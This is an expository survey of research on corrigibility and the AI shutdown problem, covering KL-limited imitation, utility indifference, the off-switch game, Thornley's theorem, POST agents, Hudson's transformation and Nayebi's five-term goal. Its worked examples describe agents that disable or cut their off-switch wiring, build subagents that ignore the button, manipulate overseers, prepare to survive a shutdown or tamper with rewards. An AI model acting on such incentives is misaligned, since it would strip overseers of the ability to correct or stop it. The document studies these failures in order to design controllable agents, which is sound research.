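A quantilizer needs the base distribution itself, but designers usually have only a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, warn that this difference can defeat the guarantee. They study a common method for language models. The developer first trains a base model to predict human text, then trains it further to earn rewards, and limits how far the new policy $\pi$ may move from the base model $\xi$. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

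$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)},$$

whose unit is the nat when it uses natural logarithms.

A limit on this divergence rules out any action with $\xi(a)=0$, because giving such an action positive probability would make the divergence infinite. For rare actions, the limit is weaker than the quantilizer's bound. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution, and makes a one-in-a-million event at most 100 times as likely. Another policy with the same divergence can cause that event with a probability of 38%. The divergence is an average, so a policy can make one rare action vastly more likely if it otherwise stays close to the base distribution.

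The problem gets worse when the base is an imitation, because a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the trusted person it imitates. Suppose the person never presses a certain button but, because of uncertainty about this, the imitator assigns pressing it a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. Yet a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person.

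The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable model of the person, with more weight on shorter programs. One of these models is "behave like this person until event $E$, then do whatever maximises the reward". Before $E$, it makes the same predictions as the correct model, so earlier data cannot lower its weight relative to that model. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the correct model. Once $E$ happens, a policy can therefore switch to earning near-maximal reward while diverging from the imitator by about $\Delta$ bits in total.

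Here $\Delta$ is a constant plus the lengths of the programs needed to describe the reward, the event and one number. That number combines the target score with the imitator's probability for the history so far, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the length of its program is harder to interpret. Suppose $\Delta$ is 100 bits, or about 69 nats. Over a million actions, that is less than 0.0001 nats per action, so a per-action limit that looks strict may still allow the switch.

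More data help very little because, as new events happen, the program length of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This proof and that of the 2020 theorem both use a model that is correct until $E$ and then changes. The pessimistic agent avoids $E$ because that model predicts zero reward afterwards, while a similar model lets the agent limited by KL divergence do what the person would never do.

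Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base model. With a total divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a reward of 0.5 because it counted as neutral. Agents with a limit of 10 nats stayed silent less consistently. Most of the divergence came from the teacher's first few silent turns, after which the base model also predicted silence.

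A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains such a teacher. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising plans are generally simple, an assumption on which the theorem's most worrying conclusion also depends. Cohen and colleagues say their systems were too weak to confirm the theory directly.

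The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns.

| | Left | Right | Press the button | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A of the person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | – |
| Model B of the person | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the person, so the guarantee applies to the person again. By including more models, the designer can make it as likely as desired that the correct one is kept, but the agent then asks for help more often. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently,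 and that no leading language model is trained this way.

### What the reference agent has to be like

These theorems let a designer choose a reference agent instead of listing harmful acts, but the designer needs evidence that the reference agent avoids such acts in the situations the new agent will face. For example, human traders may rarely crash the market only because they manage too little money. Their record is weak evidence of what will happen if an agent places the same orders with a thousand times as much money.

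The reference agent's error rate also has to be low enough for the number of agents in use. If the quantilizer's chance of causing a crash is at most one in ten thousand, a million such agents that each choose once could cause up to 100 crashes on average. Measuring a base rate of one in a million takes millions of observations, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened.

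The right reference agent also depends on the danger. An ordinary maximiser is a reasonable reference for excluding pointless offsetting, since it has no penalty to offset. It is a poor reference for protecting the off-switch, because it would usually disable the switch. A human mentor is better for that purpose, because a person who operates a robot has little reason to keep it running against its owners' wishes. If the mentor never disables the switch and the other assumptions hold, Cohen and Hutter's theorem implies that the agent is unlikely ever to disable it, even without an impact penalty.

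## Which corrigibility theorems need no impact penalty?

Several results about the off-switch need neither an impact penalty nor the mentor that Cohen and Hutter's theorem requires. They rely on changing the agent's goal or preferences so that it no longer gains by avoiding shutdown.

### Compensation for shutdown

In 2015 Soares and colleagues examined one such change, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's known as utility indifference. The agent has an ordinary goal $U_N$, which applies while nobody presses the shutdown button, and a goal $U_S$, which rewards shutting down after a press. The designer adds a correction to $U_S$ so that the agent expects the same score with or without a press. If $a$ is the agent's action before anyone decides whether to press, the correction is

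$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid a,\text{no press}]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid a,\text{press}].$$

Write $N$ and $S$ for these two expectations, and $p$ for the probability of a press. The agent values the action at

$$(1-p)N+p\,(S+N-S)=N.$$

The probability of a press cancels, so the agent won't pay to change it.

The earlier agent expects 0.9 if it keeps running and faces a one-half chance of shutdown. Without the correction, it prefers to disable its switch for 0.8. Suppose that after a press the agent scores 1 on $U_S$ for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. The correction is then $0.9-1=-0.1$, so leaving the switch alone is worth $0.5\cdot0.9+0.5\cdot(1-0.1)=0.9$, more than the 0.8 from disabling it. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down, because shutting down is worth 0.9 and carrying on is worth −0.1.

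But the agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no incentive to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose and mending it would lower the agent's utility by 0.01, the agent leaves it loose. If it needs copper and the button's wire is the nearest source, it cuts the wire to gain 0.01. It will also build a subagent that ignores the button if doing so yields slightly more utility, because the correction makes up for any loss the subagent causes on $U_S$. Utility indifference therefore fails two of the 2015 requirements: repairing safety measures and preserving them as the agent builds new systems. It removes one motive for deceiving the programmers and leaves any others in place.

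The correction above can give the agent a reason to cause a press. Suppose a risky plan scores 1 when it succeeds, which is half the time, and 0 when it fails, and the programmers press the button only when they see it fail. The plan has always succeeded when nobody presses, so the agent values it at 1 and prefers it to a safe plan worth 0.8. The agent therefore gains by arranging for people to press the button after bad news. A designer can avoid this by basing the correction on what would have happened if something had blocked the press, which makes the risky plan worth 0.5. That version needs a model of events that never occur, and it doesn't give the agent a reason to repair the wire.

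### A robot unsure of what a person wants

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), describes the 2015 result as achieving indifference at best. They wanted a robot with a positive reason to keep its off-switch, and gave it one by having it treat a press as evidence about what the person wants.

In their game, the robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot tries to maximize the person's utility, which is $U$ if the action is taken and 0 if the robot is switched off. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

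Suppose a robot could delete old files from an office server. It assigns a 70% probability to the owner wanting this, in which case deleting them is worth 10, and a 30% probability to her not wanting it, in which case deleting them is worth −10.

| Robot's choice | She wants it (70%) | She doesn't (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
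| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The robot waits, because the owner will stop it in exactly the cases where it would do harm. In general, a rational person turns $U$ into $\max(U,0)$, and

$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb E[U],0).$$

The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The difference is

$$\Delta=\min\bigl\{\mathbb E[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb E[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\bigr\},$$

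which here is the smaller of 7 and 3. This is Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Even if it is 99% sure that the owner wants the files gone, waiting is worth 9.9 and deleting at once 9.8. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't hurt an ordinary maximiser.

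The owner's choice has to depend on $U$. If the owner pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, so the robot would delete the files at once. Even an owner who is usually right may not be good enough. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $7-10\varepsilon$, and the robot stops waiting once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.3. If the robot is 99% sure, it stops waiting once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.01. In this example, the robot defers only while the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

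A robot that is certain of $U$ therefore defers only to a person who never makes a mistake that matters, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in a corollary. They don't think this is always a defect, since a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off-switch to a toddler on board. But as a robot learns about its owner, it becomes more certain and has less reason to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance this requires. A robot that is too certain may stop deferring to an irrational person, and one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

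That paper treated an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this artificial. In their version, the person is rational within limits and may confuse options of similar value. The robot learns her tastes from her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. They also conclude that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

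The main objection, made by Hudson (2026) in *Corrigibility Transformation*, is that the theorem assumes an agent that already tries to maximise a person's utility, and nobody knows how to build one reliably. If a faulty goal makes the robot value the deletion at 10 regardless of what the owner thinks, her press gives it no information relevant to its goal.

A benevolent goal isn't enough to make an agent corrigible once the agent regards that goal as settled. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that such an agent gains by making people less likely to use their power to override it. An agent that values human welfare has no reason to kill everyone, but it may have a reason to manipulate the few people who can override it. If a hundred people oversee an agent that serves eight billion, and the agent adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, the overseers carry only one eighty-millionth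 of the total weight.

### When each side knows only part

Theorem 1 also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to $U$. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that giving the person or the AI more information can make the AI wait either more or less.

The example of the files illustrates this, with new figures. The robot knows whether a backup exists, and the owner knows whether anybody still uses the files, but neither can tell the other. The four cases are equally likely, and deleting the files is worth the following amounts.

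| | Files not in use | Files in use |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 10 | 4 |
| No backup | 2 | −10 |

If the robot always waits, the owner lets it delete the files when they aren't in use, since the average payoff from deletion is then 6. When they are in use, the average is −3 and she switches the robot off. The expected payoff is $(10+2)/4=3$. The only optimal strategy is for the robot to delete the files at once whenever a backup exists and wait otherwise, which gives $(10+4+2+0)/4=4$. The robot therefore bypasses the off-switch half the time, even though both sides are rational and want the same thing.

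If the robot knew nothing about backups, it would always wait, because waiting is worth 3 and deleting at once is worth only 1.5. Information about backups makes it defer less. If the owner had that information too, she would stop the robot only in the one bad case, and always waiting would again be as good as anything else.

In this example, bypassing the switch is the better choice by the owner's own standards. That gives little reassurance to a designer who isn't sure the robot has the right standards. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* likewise treats the incentive to avoid shutdown as worth understanding whether or not shutdown would be good.

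### Thornley's theorem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from general conditions on an agent's preferences. Unlike the theorems of Soares and colleagues, it doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility. The agent is in a state where it can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If it leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability $g$. Trying to prevent a press lowers this to $f$, and trying to cause one raises it to $h$. The three actions differ only in these probabilities.

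The theorem has six conditions. A lottery here is a set of possible histories with their probabilities.

1. *Option set independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
2. *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Monotonicity.* If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X to a lower one, with Y otherwise.
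4. *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries.* Moving probability between two equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference to it.
5. *Backward induction.* It predicts what it would choose at the next step in each case, and uses this to decide what to do now.
6. *Indifference to attempted button manipulation.* It doesn't care in itself whether it tried to influence the button, only about the rest of the history.

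Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

In rough outline, the proof first uses backward induction to show that the agent knows what would follow in each case. The sixth condition makes the same continuation equally good whichever of the three actions came before it, and the fourth lets the agent swap equally good continuations without changing its ranking. All three actions therefore offer the same two outcomes with different probabilities. By monotonicity, the agent prefers the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely, and the first two conditions let it combine these comparisons into one ranking. For example, with $f=0.1$, $g=0.5$ and $h=0.9$, an agent that prefers to keep running has a 90% chance of doing so if it tries to prevent the press and a 50% chance if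 it leaves the button alone.

Two further theorems limit the obvious ways to avoid this result. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept.

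Thornley recommends using such theorems to guide design, since an agent that is guaranteed to leave its button alone must violate at least one condition. An AUP agent violates the sixth condition because it assigns a penalty to disabling its switch, so it isn't indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to disable the switch.

### Preferences after a request

David Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but disputes what it shows about real dangers. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he distinguishes an agent's preferences before someone asks it to stop from its preferences afterward. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem describes preferences before any request, and a request might change them.

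A shutdown request might change the agent's beliefs. Suppose continued operation is worth 1 if all goes well and −100 if it leads to catastrophe, and shutdown is worth 0. The agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, so running is worth about 0.9. People would request shutdown in 90% of the cases that are heading for catastrophe and in 1% of the others. After a request, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 8% and running is worth about −7.3, so the agent prefers to shut down.

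The other possibility is that the agent respects people's wishes for their own sake. It then prefers obeying a request to defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same, which violates the sixth condition.

Only the change in beliefs gives the agent a reason to let people make the request. In the example, an agent that can hear requests expects a value of about 0.98, compared with 0.9 for one that has blocked them. Respect for requests doesn't provide this reason on its own. An agent that values an uninterrupted task at 1, obeying a request at 0.2 and defying it at 0 will try to avoid hearing requests, even though it will obey any it hears.

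Thorstad argues that anyone who infers an existential risk from Thornley's theorem would have to show that agents will care so little about human preferences that they ignore urgent warnings. A designer who wants a guarantee would instead have to show that the agent does care about those preferences, which requires the off-switch game's assumption about the robot's goal again.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

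Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent to which the theorem doesn't apply. The agent has "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Pressing the shutdown button makes the trajectory shorter, so the agent has no preference between being shut down and carrying on.

The agent's lack of preference here must be what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which survives a small improvement to either side, rather than indifference. Suppose the agent prefers three coins in two steps to two coins in two steps. If it were indifferent between each of these and five coins in five steps, transitivity would make it indifferent between three coins and two, contradicting its preference for three. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete. Clark notes that such an agent falls outside the argument about settled goals, which assumes complete preferences.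 *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences, in a version of the off-switch problem where the person can explicitly tell the robot to shut down and the robot can block that instruction.

Real choices are between options that could each lead to histories of different lengths, and POST alone doesn't settle how the agent ranks them. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies Neutrality+, which means the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The following example gives equal weight to a short history, in which people shut the agent down, and a long one. Preventing shutdown costs half a coin in both histories.

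| | Chance of shutdown | Coins if short | Coins if long | Ordinary expected value | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 50% | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prevent a press | 10% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

An ordinary maximiser prevents the button from being pressed. The neutral agent leaves the button alone, because the only benefit of interfering is a change in the probabilities, which it ignores. For the same reason, it wouldn't give anything up to hide a subagent from people who might shut that subagent down.

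Hudson objects that the agent ignores the probabilities even when one of them is tiny. Suppose people have ordered a shutdown, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it fails and the agent keeps running. The agent can finish its work tidily, which is worth 0.5 if it shuts down and 0.2 if it keeps running. Or it can use its remaining time to prepare to survive, which is worth 0.4 if it shuts down and 0.9 if it keeps running. An ordinary maximiser would finish tidily, because the shutdown will almost certainly succeed. An agent that gives the two outcomes equal weight values finishing tidily at 0.35 and preparing at 0.65, so it prepares to survive. Hudson concludes that the proposal does not ensure corrigibility.

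A designer could give long histories a weight of only 1%. Tidying would then be worth 0.497 and preparing 0.405. But the weight can't depend on the actual probability, or the agent would again have a reason to change that probability. An agent with a fixed weight of 1% would neglect long tasks even on days when nobody intends to shut it down.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to be neutral about how long a history lasts, so that they choose at random between histories of different lengths. Thorstad objects that this makes them perform worse. In his example, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can gain three more steps by pressing a button. If it can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one, an ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two coins, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5.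 If the long game offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. The neutral agent still scores as fully useful on Cullen and colleagues' measure, which compares its result for each length only with the best possible for that length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

How much this matters depends on why the history would be longer. If the agent would extend it by resisting shutdown, the designer gives up the coins in exchange for safety. If the agent would extend it by charging its battery, the designer loses useful work without making the agent safer, as with AUP.

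### Shutdown as the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) instead makes shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its second choice. The agent works in a deliberately weak sandbox (a restricted computing environment) with an off-switch just outside it. His informal theorem states that developers will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities if four assumptions hold for every dangerous level of capability: (1) some lower level is enough to escape the sandbox; (2) the developers test an AI between the two levels before any stronger one; (3) that AI escapes and presses the off-switch at once; and (4) the developers then stop building stronger systems. The one-sentence proof is that the tested AI would have shut itself down and ended development before the dangerous one existed. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and presents them mainly as a list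 of what could go wrong. The second and fourth are about the developers' behaviour. The agent also violates the usual requirement not to cause its own shutdown, a requirement that Thorstad drops.

### Valuing actions as if the agent refused updates

Hudson's corrigibility transformation constructs a corrigible version of almost any goal. It covers all changes to an agent's goal made through channels the designer has approved, and treats shutdown as one such change.

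In the main example, an agent has to reach a target. On the way it crosses a tile that usually triggers a shutdown request, unless it first makes a detour to press a button that disables the tile. If the agent can refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, it makes the detour. If the designer rewards it for each shutdown it accepts, it may keep stepping back onto the tile until a request comes.

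Hudson lets the agent refuse updates at no cost, and then rewards it as if it had refused, whether or not it did. Each action has two versions, $a_0$, which refuses any update that arrives, and $a_1$, which accepts it. Let $Q_G(s,a_0)$ be the long-run value, under the original goal $G$, of taking the action in state $s$, refusing updates and pursuing $G$ from then on. The new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb 1[i=1],$$

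where the last term adds a small bonus $\delta$ for choosing the accepting version. The new agent is myopic, which means that it maximises this immediate reward and gives no weight to later ones.

In the example, as in Hudson's experiment, the target is worth 32, each step multiplies its value by 0.95, the tile shuts down an accepting agent with 90% probability, and the bonus is 8. We assume the direct path takes 10 steps and the path by the button takes 14, and we treat each path as a single action.

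| Choice | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct path, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Button first, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Button first, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

The transformed agent takes the direct path and accepts the shutdown. It gains nothing from the button, because its reward is already calculated as if no update will stop it. It also has no reason to trigger a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept rather than for shutting down.

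### Theorem 3.1 and its conditions

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing its survival through every approved update would not change the agent's best actions. Theorem 3.1 covers every goal $G$ that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. The transformed goal is corrigible and has an optimal policy that takes the same actions as an optimal policy for $G$, except that it accepts updates. Until the first update request, the two policies earn the same expected reward under $G$.

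A myopic agent chooses the action with the highest $R_C$, which depends on $Q_G(s,a_0)$, the value of an action that refuses updates. A guarantee against updates doesn't change that value, because the action already refuses them. The ranking of actions therefore stays the same, which proves that the goal is corrigible. The bonus is the same for every action, so the best action under $G$ remains the best, but in the version that accepts updates.

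The second part also assumes that two agents who take the same action cause the same outcomes, even if their goals differ. This may not hold if people treat an agent differently because they know it accepts correction, though Hudson expects this to work in the agent's favour. Another result shows that, under the same assumption, no agent with a different corrigible goal scores higher by the original standard as long as updates never take effect.

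Myopia is essential. Suppose the agent instead discounts later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. It expects about 27.2 at every later step if it keeps running, and nothing after a shutdown. If it refuses, it loses the bonus of 8 but avoids a 90% chance of losing all later rewards, so it accepts only if

$$8>0.9\cdot27.2\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This fails once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.25. A larger bonus helps, but it also makes later rewards larger, so no bonus is enough once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.53. Hudson considers it reasonable that a trained system would be myopic by default and would acquire long-term goals only if training rewarded them, but says that nobody can be certain.

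The agent must also be able to refuse correction without losing value. If refusing lowered the value by 5, the direct path with refusal would be worth only 14.2. Pressing the button would be worth 15.6, so the transformed agent would press it. The designer therefore has to give the agent an effective way to refuse correction and rely on the bonus to keep the agent from using it.

Every other way of blocking updates must reduce the agent's reward. If the button lay on the direct path, pressing it and leaving it alone would earn the same reward, and the theorem wouldn't determine which the agent does. Hudson therefore advises building update channels so that disrupting them always reduces the agent's reward at least a little. This can still fail if the disruption is useful. If the route past the button were one step shorter than the direct path, it would be worth 20.2 before the bonus, and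 the agent would take it and disable the tile on the way. The agent would have no motive to avoid shutdown, but nobody could shut it down through that tile. The agent with utility indifference cut its button's wire for the same reason.

Hudson extends the transformation to subagents by penalizing the creation of any agent that isn't itself corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson doesn't give a general definition of these actions, but suggests using actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal as a short-term approximation. This extension also needs a specification of what counts as a subagent, which Armstrong doubted anyone could give.

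Even if every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will accept updates. Until somebody intervenes, the transformed agent does whatever best serves the original goal. If knocking over a shelf would serve that goal by saving time, the agent knocks it over. Hudson acknowledges that serious damage may occur before anyone can request an update.

The reward may favour plans that are dangerous to interrupt, since it values each action as if no update will take effect. In the reactor example, suppose the original goal gives 0.9 for building the dangerous parts first, because this is faster, and 0.8 for starting with the safety systems. The transformed agent starts with the dangerous parts. If people then tell it to shut down, it does so at once and leaves a reactor without safety systems. Hudson leaves the prevention of such harm to the choice of the original goal, and names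 AUP and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent as possible ways to add the missing caution.

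## Can obedience and low impact be proved together?

An impact penalty could add the caution that Hudson's transformed agent lacks. Aran Nayebi combines obedience and low impact in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, where a version of AUP is one of five terms in the agent's goal. Nayebi describes the result as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game.

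### Five terms in one score

The setting is one round of the off-switch game in which the robot and its owner each know only part of the situation, except that the robot can also send her a message when it moves. It maximises the weighted sum

$$U=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5.$$

The weights in the last column are an example that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

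| Term | What it measures | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | −1 or +1 | 50 |
| $U_2$, switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the off-switch works | −1 to 0 | 40 |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or +1 | 30 |
| $U_4$, low impact | Minus an impact penalty | −1 to 0 | 25 |
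| $U_5$, task | Ordinary usefulness, limited to between $-B$ and $B$ | −1 to 1 (with $B=1$) | 1 |

The impact penalty averages the changes in $k$ auxiliary functions $u_i$, each with values between 0 and 1:

$$U_4=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl|\mathbb E_{b_\varnothing}[u_i]-\mathbb E_{b'}[u_i]\bigr|.$$

Here $b_\varnothing$ is what the robot would believe about the next state if it did nothing for one step, and $b'$ is what it believes after its own move and the owner's reply.

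Turner's AUP measures how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, whereas this formula applies each function directly to the state. One function Nayebi suggests measures whether somebody could switch the robot off within a few steps if the robot stayed idle. Another records whether the robot's five terms and their weights are unchanged. Neither depends on what the robot itself could do, so Armstrong's robot would gain nothing under this penalty by blocking its own moves. However, this also means that the penalty limits the robot's power only if the designer includes functions that measure power.

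Nayebi corrected two definitions from the July 2025 version. The first compared the future with the current state, a baseline that can penalise a robot for accepting shutdown. The second defined a working switch so broadly that every switch counted as working. The February 2026 version uses a stepwise inaction baseline and marks each state as "on" or "off".

### Theorem 1

The theorem requires the weights to decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, and to satisfy three further conditions, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

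$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $c$ is the smallest non-zero impact penalty that can occur. With $c=0.1$, the example weights pass, since $50>43.5$, $30>13.5$ and $25>20$.

Under these conditions, every optimal robot waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and incurs no impact penalty. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. The proof compares the worst result of good behaviour with the best result of bad behaviour.

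| Good behaviour, at its worst | Score | Bad behaviour, at its best | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, but lies and has the largest impact | −6 | Acts at once or switches itself off | −19 |
| Waits and tells the truth | 54 | Waits and lies | 21 |
| Waits, tells the truth and has no impact | 79 | Waits and tells the truth, with the smallest impact | 78.5 |

Good behaviour wins each comparison, so a robot that did anything else could improve its score.

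The first row is not very surprising, because $U_1$ directly rewards the robot for waiting. In the original off-switch game, the robot waits because it can learn something about what its owner wants from her choice. Here the designer makes deference part of the goal, and the proof shows that no other term outweighs it. Soares and colleagues objected to this kind of solution when they compared penalties to cooling a faulty toaster. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi also noted that an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. The bound $B$ prevents this. But if the designer assumes $B=1$ and the task can be worth 200, the robot loses 100 by not waiting and may gain 200 by acting at once.

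One advantage of assuming deference is that the owner doesn't have to be rational. The robot waits no matter what it expects her to do, even if she presses the switch at random. The disadvantage is that a self-driving car with these weights would also wait for a toddler's approval.

In the earlier office files example, the robot did best by bypassing its owner whenever a backup existed. Here it can tell her about the backup, and always waiting for her is then just as good.

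The weight $\alpha_2$ appears in none of the three gaps. In this game, the robot can disable the switch only by acting at once, which $U_1$ already prevents. The switch-access term would matter if an approved action could damage the switch, for example if the owner let the robot move a cupboard and the robot cut the switch's wire while moving it. The proof excludes this by assuming that the switch always works after the robot waits.

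### When the owner approves an action with side effects

The claim that the robot incurs no impact penalty also assumes that there is a true message that leads to no impact, because the proof substitutes such a message for any message that leads to one. But the penalty covers the effects of an action that the owner has approved, and most useful work affects something.

Suppose the robot offers to tidy a shelf. Tidying it is worth 1 to the owner and has the smallest possible penalty, 0.1. With the example weights, the outcomes score as follows.

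| Owner's reply | Deference and truthfulness | Impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows it | 80 | −2.5 | 1 | 78.5 |
| Refuses and switches the robot off | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The robot therefore prefers her to refuse. If it knows something true that would discourage her, such as that the job will be noisy, it gains by telling her. This follows from the definitions, though Nayebi doesn't discuss the case. This incentive conflicts with the requirement that the robot should not try to cause its own shutdown. The truthfulness term prevents the robot from giving false reasons, but true ones are enough here.

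Turner's impact budget leaves room for small effects like this one. The third weight gap removes this flexibility by making even the smallest penalty outweigh the whole task. The February 2026 version mentions a variant that ignores penalties up to a threshold $\tau$:

$$U_4^{(\tau)}=-\max\{0,\ \text{penalty}-\tau\}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the robot would tidy the shelf, but the designer still has to choose how much impact to allow, as with Turner's $N$.

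### Why not use a single reward?

Nayebi motivates the five terms with an impossibility result, Proposition 1. It concerns an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward in environments with three features:

- shutting down gives zero reward from then on;
- a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward;
- some catastrophic states give a positive reward, because the designer's measure is faulty.

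No single reward makes the agent meet all five conditions of the shutdown problem in every such environment. The agent resists shutdown whenever it expects a positive reward from continuing. It tampers because no other action yields as much reward. It passes through a catastrophic state if doing so leads to a large enough reward.

The result is a useful warning, but its conclusion is close to its assumptions. It also seems to apply to Nayebi's own agent over many steps, because a weighted sum of five terms is still one number. Nayebi replies that the weight gaps avoid the problem by making the safety terms dominate the bounded task reward, but the safety terms don't dominate a tampering action that replaces the whole sum. The example robot can score at most 81 per step. If tampering raised its score to 163 on every later step, a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 would gain at least 738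 later and lose at most 167 now. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because its game lasts one round and contains no tampering action.

### Whether obedience benefits anyone

A corrigible robot isn't necessarily beneficial, or vice versa. An obedient robot may still do harm if its owner gives bad instructions. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the owner approves everything. The robot waits, tells the truth and obeys, and the outcome is worth −2. In another example, a robot disables its off switch and does something useful, so it is beneficial without being corrigible.

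In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give three conditions that together guarantee that a person is no worse off for having the agent. They score outcomes for her on a scale where 0 is neutral.

1. *Obedience.* If she requests shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any subagents.
2. *Vigilance.* She requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect stopping to be better than continuing.
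3. *Caution.* If the agent were shut down, her expected utility would be at least 0.

The proof splits situations into those where stopping is better and those where it isn't. In the first case, a vigilant person requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so she gets the value of shutdown. In the second, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Her expected utility is therefore at least the value of always shutting down, and caution means that this value is 0 or more.

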